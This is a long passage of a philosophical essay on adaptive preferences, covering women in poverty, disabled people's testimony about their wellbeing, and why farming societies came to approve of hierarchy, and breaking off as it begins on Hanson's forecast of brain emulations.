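Khader warns that outsiders easily see adaptation where there is none, and LibreTexts lists three mistakes from her book. An observer may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, and conclude that a woman likes working at the kiln when there is no other employer. He may miss a trade-off, as when a mother eats too little to pay for her daughter's schooling and knows exactly what she is giving up. Or he may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar setting, and pity a woman for her crowded house when she enjoys the company.

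An outsider can't rule out these mistakes without asking the woman herself, which is one reason Khader wants development workers to deliberate with people instead of overriding them. A worker who suspects that a group's preferences are adaptive first talks with the group to find out how the preferences affect its members' basic flourishing. If the worker still suspects this afterward, they all look for a strategy for change together. Ina Conradie worked similarly with women in a South African township. Khader also objects to describing such women as lacking autonomy, because that encourages others to make decisions for them. She thinks that even a woman who really has absorbed a low view of herself should have a say in any attempt to change her life.

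Khader's third clause supports this policy. If a preference is adaptive only when the woman would probably drop it in better conditions, then improving her conditions and talking to her should usually be enough to change it. If she keeps the preference even then, we have some reason to think we misjudged it. Khader can therefore hold that a woman is entitled to decide even when her preference is not good evidence of what benefits her.

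### Would they choose otherwise?

Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), argues that Western writers tend to imagine women in other cultures either as prisoners, on whom men force a practice, or as dupes, who accept it completely. She discusses women in a secluded Muslim community in Delhi who wore the veil. They knew that veiling was uncomfortable and that seclusion restricted their schooling and movement, but also that these practices gave them respectability and standing. They accepted the parts they didn't want because they couldn't get the others separately. Narayan thinks we should regard a normal adult's choice as autonomous unless someone literally coerces her, even if all her options are bad.

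Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, applies a similar idea to Nussbaum's cases. Baber distinguishes desires, which people feel, from preferences, which are dispositions to choose. A woman prefers one thing to another if she would choose it after proper thought and with the relevant information, even if she never yearns for it. Vasanti most preferred a home without beatings, then a home with occasional beatings, then no home. She thought the first was unavailable because, by custom, her family would not take her back. But they did, and she left. Her ranking stayed the same throughout, and only her beliefs about her options changed.

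Baber gives the same account of Jayamma, who would have taken a better job if there had been one but saw no point in getting upset. The women outside Mahabubnagar had never liked dirty water but had good reason to think protest was useless. Baber contrasts them with the bank employees whom a robber held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One hostage asked the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and later said that all her values had changed. Baber argues that this woman's preferences really did adapt, because she did not take the better option when she could.

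If Baber is right, Sen's widows are not a counterexample to a utilitarianism that counts preferences instead of reported satisfaction. A widow who told the interviewer that she was well would probably still have accepted medicine. By Baber's measure she was badly off in 1944, because what she had ranked far below what she would have chosen. The same reasoning answers Elster's complaint about the fox, who on this view preferred the grapes all along and so lost something when he couldn't reach them.

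Baber accuses Nussbaum of guessing what Jayamma thought, but Baber's own account is also a guess. Baber's reading of Vasanti and the village women has some support, because we know what they did when their options improved. The dispute over Jayamma is about what she thought when she had no better option, and her silence fits either reading. Both might be true, if she would have taken a better-paid job but didn't think anyone was wronging her.

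Survey figures on wife-beating raise a harder question for Baber's view. In 19 countries, at least a third of women said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. That share fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013 in Nigeria, and from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period in Benin. Baber suspects that many of the women were reporting the local rules, because someone who has never met another moral code may not distinguish what is allowed from what is right. In several African countries, secondary education and household wealth were the best predictors of rejecting wife-beating. In many of the countries, women who earned money were at least as likely as other women to accept the practice, although Sen expects paid work to change how women see their interests. Khader could cite the same figures to support her third clause, since women in better conditions accepted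 wife-beating less often.

When a woman would take the better option if she knew of it and could get it, Khader and Baber agree that she would be better off with it, and differ mainly over whether to say that her preference has changed. They differ more seriously over a woman who knows about other ways of life and still prefers one in which her husband may beat her. Baber allows that there may be such women. On Baber's account, satisfying their preferences would make them better off, while Nussbaum would still say they lack something important.

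A lot also depends on what counts as relevant information. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Nussbaum objects that Brandt couldn't apply this test without relying on his own values. For example, he thought the process would remove people's prejudice against refuse collectors because their culture had taught it to them, but it had also taught them to care about the poor. Baber wants women to know about other moral codes as well as other jobs. A woman who changes her mind after learning about them may be discovering what she always preferred or acquiring a new preference, and the change in her choices doesn't show which.

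### Do people in poverty complain?

If deprivation generally silenced complaint, people in poor countries would be about as satisfied with their living standards as people in rich ones. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) compares average incomes with answers to the Gallup World Poll from 2006 to 2008, and finds that people in poorer countries tend to be less satisfied. (Being dissatisfied with one's living standards is not the same as thinking one's life isn't worth living.)

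The poll is good evidence against complete adaptation, but it is consistent with a lot of partial adaptation. If living standards in two countries deserve 8 and 2 out of 10, and adaptation closes half the gap, people in the poorer country will report a 5. They would still be clearly less satisfied, but anyone who relied on their answers would underestimate their deprivation by half. National averages may also hide groups such as widows, who could be much more resigned than their neighbours.

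Research that looks directly for adaptation has had mixed results. LibreTexts cites David Clark, who concluded in 2009 that the evidence in development studies gives the idea only limited support and is often hard to interpret. Tania Burchardt, however, used a study that followed British people born in 1970 and found that, among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. Some may simply have needed the wages, though, which would be a trade-off of the kind Khader warns about.

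 Sen's widows are better seen as an extreme case, and most people in poverty probably notice most of what they lack.

### When conditions never improve

Khader's third clause is easiest to apply when conditions improve somewhere, because an observer can then compare people before and after, or one group with another. That comparison may never be possible for descendants in a Malthusian condition. Suppose they all work sixteen hours a day, have almost no time for rest or friends, and call it a good life. If rest and friendship are part of their basic flourishing, their preference meets the first two clauses.

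The third clause can still be true of them. A sugar lump in a sealed jar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and it may likewise be true that these people would have wanted shorter hours in a richer world. This is hard to test. Someone could support a few of them in comfort for some years, but adults may keep the habits of a lifetime, so it would be better to raise some of their children in comfort and see what the children want. If everyone in the population earns just enough to survive, somebody else would have to go without to pay for that comfort.

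If selection has favoured people who like long hours, then what most of their richer ancestors, including us, wanted doesn't tell us what the descendants would want in the same conditions. Suppose that Ivo's society, with 90 leisure-lovers and 320 people who live for work, becomes so poor that all 410 have to work sixteen hours a day, and that after a while they all say they are content. In better conditions, only the 90 would have wanted something else. By Khader's definition, then, 22 per cent of them have an adaptive preference, although all 410 give the same answer.

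If the workers keep doubling for another five generations while the leisure-lovers only replace themselves, there will be 10,240 workers and still 90 leisure-lovers. The share of people with an adaptive preference will have fallen below 1 per cent, although nobody's life will have improved. The charge of adaptation applies to a smaller share of people the longer selection continues.

Nussbaum has an argument that doesn't depend on what anyone would have wanted. She argues that even if we could reliably adapt people to a very low standard of living, that would not settle what is good or right, because a failure to get enough food matters whether or not the person minds. This seems to apply to Ivo's descendants as much as to the widows. But she also thinks it implausible to pursue such goods without any regard to human desire, and she is confident in her list partly because she believes informed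 people would largely want what is on it. Hardly any of the 10,330 would want more rest, however much they knew. She would have to either say that rest is good for them anyway, which brings her closer to the platonism she rejects, or accept that their list is different.

The Malthusian case also differs from the Indian ones in what protest can achieve. The local government could provide clean water to the village outside Mahabubnagar, so the women had reason to protest. In a Malthusian population, extra output soon goes to support extra people, so complaining won't raise anyone's income for long unless people also agree to limit their numbers. If they can't agree, coming to terms with long hours looks more like giving up on the opera than like accepting unfair pay. If they could agree but don't because nobody minds the hours, their contentment helps keep them poor, much as the wife's low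 opinion of her needs left her with 30 units instead of 40.

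## Disabled people who value being disabled

Khader's condition that an adaptive preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing is easy to apply to the women outside Mahabubnagar, because nobody disputes that hunger and dirty water harmed them. It is much harder to apply to disability. Many deaf people, wheelchair users and others say that their lives are good and that they would not choose to be otherwise. Some psychologists and philosophers suspect that these people have adapted and no longer want what they can't have. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks those who make this charge assume what they are trying to prove.

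Barnes holds that physical disability is a "mere difference", which makes a person's body unusual but doesn't by itself make her life better or worse. In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her 2016 book, she allows that a disability can make a particular person's life worse, depending on what else it comes with, and that disability may always cause some harm. Similarly, a gay man in a hostile town may be worse off than his straight brother, but it doesn't follow that being gay is a misfortune in itself. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, much of her evidence is the testimony of disabled people who value their experience of disability. If adaptation makes that testimony worthless, her case loses most of its support.

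### Barnes's argument

Barnes took up the charge in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and gave it a chapter of the book. She asks which account of adaptive preferences the critic is using. On Elster's account, far too many preferences would count as adaptive, because few of anyone's preferences form in the way he requires. Bovens's account would cover too few for the critic's purpose, since many disabled people's preferences fit well with everything else they value. For example, a deaf woman who loves sign language, jokes that work only in sign, and her circle of signing friends has reasons that fit her preference for being deaf.

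On the model Barnes draws from Sen and Nussbaum, a preference is adaptive if it is for something suboptimal and was produced by limits on the person's options. Limits alone can't make a preference suspect, because everybody's body limits their options. A man can't give birth, and a gay man can't have a biological child with his partner. Yet if a man says he is glad to be a man, people don't usually tell him that he has merely adjusted to a body he didn't choose.

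So the critic has to rely on the word "suboptimal". But whether disability is suboptimal is exactly what the testimony is about. The critic reasons in a circle: disability is bad, so anyone who values it values something bad, so her preference is adaptive, so we can ignore her testimony that disability isn't bad.

Counting how many people say they are content doesn't remove the circularity. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people with some condition say they are content. An observer who is certain that the condition ruins every life will conclude that all 80 have adapted, while one who thinks it ruins 20 of the 100 lives will conclude that nobody has. To settle their disagreement, they would need evidence about the condition that doesn't depend on either opinion, as Sen had with the death rates of Indian women.

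Barnes doesn't think common sense can supply it. Marsh (2019) quotes her remark that most people in the 1950s thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight, and that Europeans in the 1200s probably thought the same about being female. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker less credit than she deserves. Barnes thinks that people who routinely attribute disabled people's testimony to adaptation commit this injustice.

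Some of her critics' arguments don't start from common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) sets out several. One is that disability closes off options and that having fewer options is bad for people. David Wasserman and Adrienne Asch reply that the good things in life come in many forms, and that most people have more ways of reaching them than they need. A deaf person, for example, can find in painting what a blind person finds in music. Jeff McMahan argues that a person with every disability at once would surely be worse off than most people, so each disability must contribute something to that harm. But losing every ability could be bad for someone even if losing one isn't, just as a town with five bridges may lose one without inconvenience but be stranded if it loses them all.

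If any of these arguments works, the critic has a rebutting reason against the testimony and can then use adaptation to explain why so many disabled people disagree. But the argument will already have shown that disability is bad without relying on adaptation.

### How disabled people rate their lives

In surveys, most disabled people rate their quality of life as high, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Non-disabled people tend to guess that it is much lower, so outsiders' guesses are a poor guide. Some disability scholars wrongly cite this research as showing that disabled people rate their lives about the same as everyone else. The philosopher Avram Hiller published a review of the literature in 2023 and summarises his findings in *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025). On average, disabled people have significantly lower wellbeing than non-disabled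 people, though their wellbeing is typically still good. Ableism, meaning prejudice and barriers against disabled people, accounts for some of the gap. But chronic pain and poor sleep play a large part in conditions such as multiple sclerosis and rheumatoid arthritis, and Hiller finds it hard to blame the pain and poor sleep entirely on ableism.

Wellbeing also varies a lot around these averages. People with spinal cord injuries have a substantially lower quality of life than people with schizophrenia. Adults born with cerebral palsy or spina bifida report wellbeing comparable to that of non-disabled adults, although young people with the same conditions don't. Hiller doubts it is worth asking how disability as a whole affects wellbeing.

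These findings also bear on a version of the charge that avoids Barnes's circle. A critic could say that disabled people would report being content whatever their condition was like, so their reports aren't evidence of their wellbeing. This would be an undercutting defeater, and it doesn't assume that disability is bad, but the evidence is against it. People who become disabled typically report a dramatic fall in wellbeing in the early years, followed by a recovery that is, on average, only partial. If they adapted completely, their wellbeing would return to its earlier level, and people with different conditions would give similar ratings. The reports are therefore evidence of wellbeing, even if partial adaptation makes them somewhat too positive.

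How much too cheerful the ratings are depends on what happens during the recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several processes, including learning new skills, changing goals, comparing oneself with different people and getting used to unpleasant experiences. Suppose a woman rates her life 8 out of 10 before a spinal injury, 3 a few months after it, and 6.5 five years later. Of the 3.5 points she regained, 1.5 came from learning to drive an adapted car and finding work, 1 from replacing marathons with chess, and 1 from comparing herself with other patients instead of her old running friends.

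Hardly anyone would call the gain from driving and work a distortion. Her move from running to chess is a gain if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, but someone who thinks some activities are better than others, whatever people want, would ask whether chess is as good for her as running was. The change of comparison looks most like a distortion, because her rating rose while her life stayed the same. But if she feels better, a hedonist, who measures wellbeing by the quality of experience, would count that as an improvement.

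### When the testimony is distorted

It would be strange if disabled people were the one group who never talked themselves into things. Some may also overstate their wellbeing because they expect other people to discount it, or say that they are fine as a way of refusing pity. And a woman who has been blind from birth can say with authority that she values her life, but not that she would be no better off sighted, because she has never lived that life. (Her sighted neighbour is equally ignorant about being blind from birth.)

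A rule against ever suspecting adaptation would have drawbacks too. A town hall might have steps at its only entrance, and a wheelchair user who lives nearby might have stopped wanting to go to meetings. If the council asks, he will say he doesn't mind. If the council must treat his preference as final, it never has to build a ramp.

The philosopher Jessica Begon separates two meanings of "adaptive preference". A preference may be an unreliable guide to a person's best interests, or it may be an unreliable guide to what a just society owes them. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, she argues that only the first kind is irrational. A disabled man may be right that he is better off spending his evenings at home than having strangers carry him up the steps of a building. The town still owes him a ramp, and we can say so without questioning his judgement.

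Rosa Terlazzo also wants to keep the concept, because it helps people criticise injustice, but without disrespecting those it describes. Her account examines the options a person had, whereas other substantive accounts examine what the person prefers. Suppose two deaf women both want to live mainly among people who sign. One went to university with interpreters, worked for a few years in a hearing firm, and then moved to a job at a deaf school. The other took a job at the same school because every other employer had turned her away. On Terlazzo's account, only the second woman falls short of autonomy, and the fault lies in her circumstances rather than in a life among signers.

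Someone still has to decide which options a person needs. If hearing is one of them, every deaf person who values being deaf lacks a needed option, and Barnes's objection applies again. If the options are things like conversation, learning and paid work, a deaf woman with good interpreters may have all of them. Nussbaum ran into this problem because earlier versions of her list of capabilities included the use of all five senses, which would have meant that no blind or deaf person could flourish. Since about 2000 she has required only that people be able to use whichever senses they have.

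Terlazzo's account works case by case, and Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that any good account must. He says that neither the view that adaptation damages a person's autonomy nor the view that it damages her wellbeing supports the blanket claim that it distorts disabled people's judgements of their own lives. He criticises both disability scholars and mainstream bioethicists for sometimes making such claims.

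### Does adaptation explain anything?

Dale Dorsey goes further than Barnes in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018). Dorsey takes no position on whether the standard examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Something else must be wrong, either with what the person prefers or with how the preference formed. Several cases already discussed fit this claim.

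| Case | Did limited options shape the want? | Is its object harmful? | Is there a fault in how it formed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village women who accept dirty water | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, since they lacked information |
| Rich man who risks his life climbing in winter | No | Yes | No |
| Walker who decides the closed cliff path is windy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cinema audience who want ice cream after hidden advertisements | No | No | Yes |
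| Nussbaum, who gave up on becoming an opera singer | Yes | No | No |

Adaptation is not a fault in itself, since Nussbaum's options shaped her change of ambition and that change doesn't worry us at all. The climber and the cinema audience have something wrong with their wants even though nobody limited their options.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues, against Dorsey, that adaptation sometimes brings its own error in reasoning. Even if that is right, it doesn't justify dismissing disabled people in general. To find the error in a particular person, a critic has to examine her reasons, which can't be learned from the name of her condition.

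Dorsey's argument seems strongest as a claim about what makes a preference bad. Adaptation can still make a report of contentment weaker evidence, as it did with the night worker, but it can't show that a disability is bad for the person.

### People whose lives we would not want

Barnes and Dorsey together suggest a way to test the charge that our descendants have merely adapted to their circumstances. Suppose that in a future century people live underground, spend most of their waking hours in a simulated city, and say they wouldn't live any other way. An observer today says that they have adapted. If she has to make her case without that word, she might point to poor health, to children who refuse to come back after a summer on the surface, or to a government that lies about the surface. Any of these would be a real objection. If all she can say is that she would hate to live like that,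 she is in the same position as non-disabled people who guess how good a disabled person's life is, and they tend to guess too low.

Disabled people can argue back, however, and some have lived both with and without their disability, whereas nobody will have lived both as one of us and as one of these descendants. Hanson's advice to listen to descendants before rejecting them is good once they exist, but people make many of the decisions that shape them before then.

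The two cases also differ in selection. Nobody becomes deaf because she would enjoy it, so when many deaf people say their lives are good, we learn something about deafness. In a population like Ivo's, people who are well suited to long hours have multiplied until they are the majority. Their contentment is good evidence that long hours suit them, but not that long hours would suit anyone else. We can say this without assuming that long hours are bad, so we avoid Barnes's circle.

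Accepting what contented people say about their lives also doesn't settle whether to create more people like them. Barnes denies that the mere-difference view makes it permissible to disable someone. She argues that doing so would interfere with the person's life without her consent, risk giving her a life she dislikes, and usually put her through a painful transition. Descendants born underground would have no earlier life to interfere with and no transition to make, which leaves only the risk that they will dislike their lives. Barnes accepts a similar result for infants. She holds that causing an infant to be disabled is morally on a par with causing one to be non-disabled, and admits that most people find this counterintuitive. Someone who objects to creating a population that will almost certainly like its life therefore needs a reason other than her three.

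## Farming societies that approved of hierarchy

Competition may already have changed what most people valued at least once. As far as anthropologists can tell, hunter-gatherers mostly disliked being ruled. After farming spread, most people lived under kings and masters, and many seem to have thought this right. If competition between societies caused the change, the farmers' approval of hierarchy is the largest real example of values formed under competitive pressure.

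### Energy and values

The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society captures energy favours certain values. Energy here includes food, fuel, and the work of animals and machines. Foragers captured 4,000 to 8,000 kilocalories per person a day, according to a review by Andrew Neather excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. About 2,000 of those were food. The table gives rough figures for Morris's three kinds of society and the attitudes he thinks are typical of each.

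| | Foragers | Farmers | Industrial societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilocalories per person per day | 4,000 to 8,000 | Up to about 36,000 | About 120,000 in rich countries |
| Share of deaths due to violence | About 10% | About 5% | 1 to 2% (whole world, 1900s) |
| Rule by a few | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Large differences in wealth | Bad | Good | Acceptable within limits |
| Male authority | Mild | Strong | Mostly rejected |

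Foragers worked to prevent hierarchy. When asked about the absence of chiefs, one !Kung forager in southern Africa replied that each of them was headman over himself. If a man tried to dominate a band, the others usually formed a coalition against him.

Farmers needed roads, ports and irrigation, and Morris thinks command from above prevailed over the many other ways to organise such work. He explains forced labour by the shortage of people to hire. A family with enough land to live on preferred to work it, so a ruler who wanted a pyramid found few willing labourers, and violence was a cheap way to get more. He gives two causes for male authority. Men who had land to pass on cared more about whose children would inherit it. Ploughing and irrigation also favoured upper-body strength, which left women with the housework. Skeletons from Syria suggest that by about 7000 BCE both sexes carried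 heavy loads, but only women had a form of arthritis caused by kneeling, probably to grind grain. Morris calls forced labour and patriarchy "functionally necessary" for farming societies that captured more than about 10,000 kilocalories per person a day.

Morris thinks that farmers sincerely approved of hierarchy. European reformers in the eighteenth-century countryside expected peasants to demand a share of the land, but found that most thought it proper for a few people to be rich and strong. Twentieth-century anthropologists often met villagers who regarded knowing their place as part of being a good person. Even rebels usually accused a king of breaking his side of the bargain, and wanted a better king. Morris argues that clever people would not have fallen for a trick by the elite for ten thousand years, and concludes that farmers held farming values out of common sense.

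In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Morris says that energy sets the advantages and disadvantages of people's decisions but does not determine what kind of society they have. He says that "nobody is in charge" and that those who choose badly suffer harsh consequences, though they had no way to know which choice was right.

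### How farming spread

Farming made many people worse off. Assadi notes that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and Morris cites skeletons that show worse teeth, more strain injuries and slightly shorter bodies. But farmland fed more people than the same area of wild land, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because people with Stone Age technology had no way to decide together whether the world should farm.

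*The Evolution of Value Systems* (Bisin 2017), an economist's long review of Morris's book, draws from it an explanation of how people could move step by step into a worse life. Farming destroys the habitat of wild plants and animals, so each new farmer harms everyone who still forages. Suppose ten families in a valley each get 20 units of food a year by foraging. A family that starts to farm gains 2 units, but clearing land reduces every family's food, including its own, by 1 unit. Whatever the others do, a family that switches is 1 unit better off. When all ten have switched, each gets 12. The last family to switch had to choose between 11 units as foragers and 12 as farmers, because its neighbours' farming had already ruled out 20. Bisin mentions a second harm of the same sort, since parents who have more children lower the land's yield per person without bearing that loss themselves.

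So competition did limit what people could have. It is harder to tell whether it changed their values, because farmers may have brought their opinions with them. Suppose a region has 1,000 foragers, of whom 10 per cent approve of chiefs, and 1,000 farmers, of whom 90 per cent do. Some centuries later the farmers have 8,000 descendants, 90 per cent of whom still approve. The foragers have 600 descendants, who now farm and approve at the same rate. Approval in the region has risen from 50 to 90 per cent, but only 540 of the 7,740 people who approve are descended from the foragers.

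Ancient DNA suggests that farming reached much of Europe in roughly this way, because the continent's first farmers descended mostly from people who had farmed in what is now Turkey. That can't fully explain the change in values, since those people had forager ancestors too. At some point, in several parts of the world, people who disliked chiefs had descendants who approved of them. Morris attributes this to a very large number of small contests, in which individuals decided what was right and some decisions brought better results than others. He doesn't explain in detail why those contests so often ended in the worship of kings.

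### Doubts about the evidence

To support his thesis, Morris plots the share of each present-day country's output that comes from outside farming against its score on the World Values Survey's scale from "traditional" to "secular-rational". The scale measures attitudes to religion, family and authority. Countries that depend less on farming tend to be less traditional, but the share of output accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores (R² = 0.24).

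Bisin points out that the survey covers no forager societies, so the comparison can't help explain why farmers came to approve of hierarchy. It also doesn't show whether values or methods of production changed first, and a culture of hard work, thrift and enterprise may have helped England to industrialise. Most of the correlation seems to come from a few countries with less than 80 per cent of output outside farming, which all score as traditional. Above that level the scores vary widely. Industrial societies can apparently function with many different sets of values, and farming societies may have had more choice than Morris allows. In models Bisin helped develop, parents decide how to bring up their children, and the values a population ends up with depend heavily on the values it started with.

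The better evidence for Morris is that people in the Near East, China and the Americas took up farming independently, and large farming societies in all three regions developed kings, forced labour and male authority. Bisin accepts that villages with social ranks and shared religious beliefs suited farming, but he doubts that farming came first and caused them, because historians usually describe villages, beliefs and cultivation as developing together.

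There is also little direct evidence of what peasants thought. Even in classical Athens only about one person in ten could read a little, and the people who wrote were seldom interested in peasants' opinions. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that poor people often flatter the powerful in public and mock them in private. If he is right, some of the reformers and anthropologists who reported contentment were hearing what peasants thought it safe to say, as Sen's interviewers may have done with the widows. Peasants who were pretending had not adapted, so the question of what their approval is worth arises only for those who meant what they said. Over ten thousand years, there were probably many of them.

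### Korsgaard's reply

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that even if Morris is right about why farmers approved of hierarchy, it is a further question whether they were right to approve. *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (Korsgaard 2015), her reply printed in Morris's book, separates the values that people in a society actually hold, which she calls positive values, from the values they ought to hold, which she calls real moral values. Similarly, a village's belief that its well is clean might help the village by keeping families from moving away, even though the water could be making them ill.

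Korsgaard suggests that farming gave some people their first chance to amass power and property, and that ideologies then distorted real moral values. An ideology here is a set of ideas that helps keep an arrangement in place by making it seem right. In her view, science and widespread literacy are only now beginning to correct the distortion.

Morris rejects the distinction. He thinks the only values are those biology has given all human beings and the forms these take in particular societies, and he writes that "each age gets the thought it needs". He argues, against Korsgaard among others, that nobody could have fooled the farmers for so long, but an ideology doesn't require deception. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog attributes to Marx the view that economic conditions shape the ideas of rulers and ruled alike, so that the arrangement seems natural to both. Kings who sincerely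 believed in their divine right and peasants who sincerely agreed could both have been wrong for ten thousand years.

Korsgaard, though, needs a reason to think that the farmers' values were the distorted ones. A farmer might say that the foragers' dislike of rank was the distortion, natural in a band of a dozen people but useless in a city. He could add that foragers were readier to settle quarrels by killing. If Morris's figures are roughly right, foragers were about twice as likely as farmers to die by violence, and on killing the farmers' values look like an improvement. Since the date at which an opinion became common can't show that it is false, Korsgaard has to argue directly that slavery is wrong.

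Some farmers made that argument themselves. In the 1640s, groups of Chinese peasants who called themselves "Levelling Kings" demanded to know who had given their masters the right to call them serfs. Morris notes that such demands came mostly from societies near the upper limit of what farming could produce, which fits his theory. But the classicist Richard Seaford, in his own reply to Morris, objects that a theory that treats values as adaptations to a social order can't explain how values help to overturn one. The rebels also matter to the argument over endorsement, because they are some evidence that people in farming societies could follow an explanation of why slavery is wrong, as Aristotle supposedly would have.

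### Two tests of tainted acceptance

The British philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test for approval of hierarchy that doesn't require first deciding whether hierarchy is wrong. In essays published after his death as *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he argues that people's acceptance of a justification for some power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance. He called this the critical theory principle, after a tradition of social thought about how power shapes people's beliefs.

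Imagine a villager, Tamar, who pays a tenth of her grain to a king. The king uses some of it to support priests, who tell the villagers at every festival that the gods appointed him as their shepherd. Tamar believes them and thinks the tax is just. On Williams's test, the king can't cite her belief as evidence that his rule is legitimate, because he supports the priests who taught it to her.

Tamar's neighbour also accepts the tax, but for a different reason. She remembers that the raids that killed two of her brothers stopped when the king's soldiers came. The king's power helped to cause her acceptance too, but by giving her something to approve of. Williams can hardly have meant to exclude acceptance of this kind, since otherwise no government could earn support by governing well. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) he asks whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood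 how they had come to hold it. Tamar might well give hers up if she learned who feeds the priests, but her neighbour already knows why she approves of the king.

Morris's account of early government should make the neighbour more careful. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he describes the first rulers as specialists in violence who told farmers to plough, pay their taxes and leave each other alone, or lose their farms and their lives. A farmer grateful for protection may be grateful to the person who most threatened her. Morris thinks such rulers did reduce killing overall, so her gratitude may still be partly justified.

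David Enoch's test applies more widely. In *False Consciousness for Liberals* (2020), he connects the value of consent to two kinds of autonomy, sovereignty (having the final say over one's own affairs) and non-alienation (living by commitments that are really one's own). He argues, roughly, that a preference shaped by injustice lacks autonomy in the sense of non-alienation, and that consent based on it is therefore suspect.

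The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a lord seizes the common land where a family grazed its goats. The family grows used to the idea that people like them work for others, and the son willingly goes to work for a second lord, who had no part in the seizure and treats him decently. Williams's test doesn't discount the son's acceptance of the second lord, because that lord's power did not produce it. Enoch's test does, because an injustice shaped what the son was willing to settle for.

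Enoch's test gives a clear answer for slaves. Masters captured people, beat them and sold their children, and we can see that this was unjust without consulting the slaves' opinions about rank. If a slave came to think that serving was his proper place, his enslavement probably did much to cause that belief. The test is much less help with a free farmer who reveres his king, because one would first have to show that something about the kingship was unjust. Using the farmer's tainted approval as evidence of that injustice would be the kind of circular argument that Barnes found in her critics.

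### When nobody is to blame

Tamar's king and the lord who seized the common are wrongdoers, and real farming societies had many people like them. The tests apply where masters, priests or husbands taught people to accept a low position. They apply even if no one planned for societies with such teachers to outgrow the others, because competition can spread a deception far beyond the village where it began.

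Some farming values may have spread without any lord or priest inventing them. Bisin describes a theoretical model by David Levine and Salvatore Modica in which societies expand through conflict, and those with the most resources left after feeding everyone win. The model predicts that competition will favour rules that hold down population, such as a requirement to own property before marrying and severe penalties for births outside marriage. In an imagined village that fits the model, a young couple wait to marry until they are twenty-eight and have a field of their own, and they think it shameful to marry sooner. The rule is common because villages that had it could feed more soldiers and took the land of villages that didn't.

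The couple's opinion passes both tests, because the rule doesn't justify anybody's power over them and nobody has treated them unjustly. But if their parents say that the whole region can't be mistaken about when to marry, the history of the rule is a good reply. People would agree on the rule whether or not it made them happier, as long as it helped their villages win.

Williams's test can be restated to cover this. Wide acceptance of an arrangement doesn't count in its favour if the acceptance is common only because it helped societies with that arrangement to spread. This seems right as far as it goes, and it still has some political use. A king who inherited his throne and never lied to his subjects did nothing to cause their approval, but he still couldn't cite it as evidence that kingship is good.

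The restatement has two drawbacks. First, it no longer supports a complaint. When Tamar finds out about the priests, she can accuse the king and demand that he stop, but the couple have nobody to accuse. Second, it gives outsiders little reason to interfere with the couple, because they hold their opinion as honestly as anyone holds an opinion they grew up with.

The restated test also discounts too many values. Farmers came to disapprove more strongly of killing their neighbours, and on Morris's account this view and their respect for kings both spread because orderly societies grew and disorderly ones didn't. If the history of an opinion is enough to discount it, then the farmers' agreement that murder is wrong counts for as little as their agreement that serfs should obey. Anyone who wants to treat the two differently has to ask whether what helped a society spread was also good for its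 people. Peace was, since more of them lived to old age. Forced labour built monuments and supported armies, and it is hard to see how the labourers benefited. Without a wrongdoer, then, the test depends on a judgement about what is good for people, which is the kind of judgement Korsgaard wanted and Morris hoped to do without.

Enoch's test is harder to restate. If it replaced injustice with hardship of any kind, it would discount the vocation of a nurse who chose the work because her brother was ill as a child. It could instead keep injustice without requiring a culprit. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young describes injustice of this kind in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), through the story of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when a developer buys the building. Sandy can't find another flat she can afford within reach of her job, and she faces homelessness,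 though the landlords and agents she deals with all behave lawfully and some are kind. Young calls this structural injustice. On her view, nobody in particular is guilty of it, but the people who take part in the system share a responsibility to change it together.

On this version Enoch could discount the contentment of someone in Sandy's position without finding anyone to blame. But people can share a responsibility to change things only if they are able to change them, and early farmers were not. If the ten families in the valley had agreed to keep foraging, a larger farming community would probably have taken their land. Their poverty was a misfortune, so Enoch's test would not discount their acceptance of it. If all the valleys in the region had been able to make and keep such an agreement, and the families with the best soil had refused, the other families would have had a complaint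 against them. Enoch would then have had a reason to discount the other families' later contentment, though they might have felt the same in either case.

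## Uploaded workers selected for loving their work

Robin Hanson expects something like farmers' values to return. He thinks strong cultural pressure turned foragers into farmers, that people feel less of this pressure as they get rich, and that our descendants will feel it again when they are poor. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he forecasts a society of uploads, which he calls "ems" (short for brain emulations), who care more than we do about honour, order, religion and hard work, and less about leisure and variety. No em exists, but Hanson gives economic reasons for each feature of their lives, and we can use these to work out where their love of work would come from.

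### Hanson's forecast

Hanson assumes that within a century or so engineers will be able to make uploads by scanning people's brains. He also assumes that they will do this before anyone builds other software that can do most human jobs. In *Book Review*, a post about Hanson's book, Alexander (2016) found the arguments for the second assumption weak, and progress in AI since then has made it look less likely.

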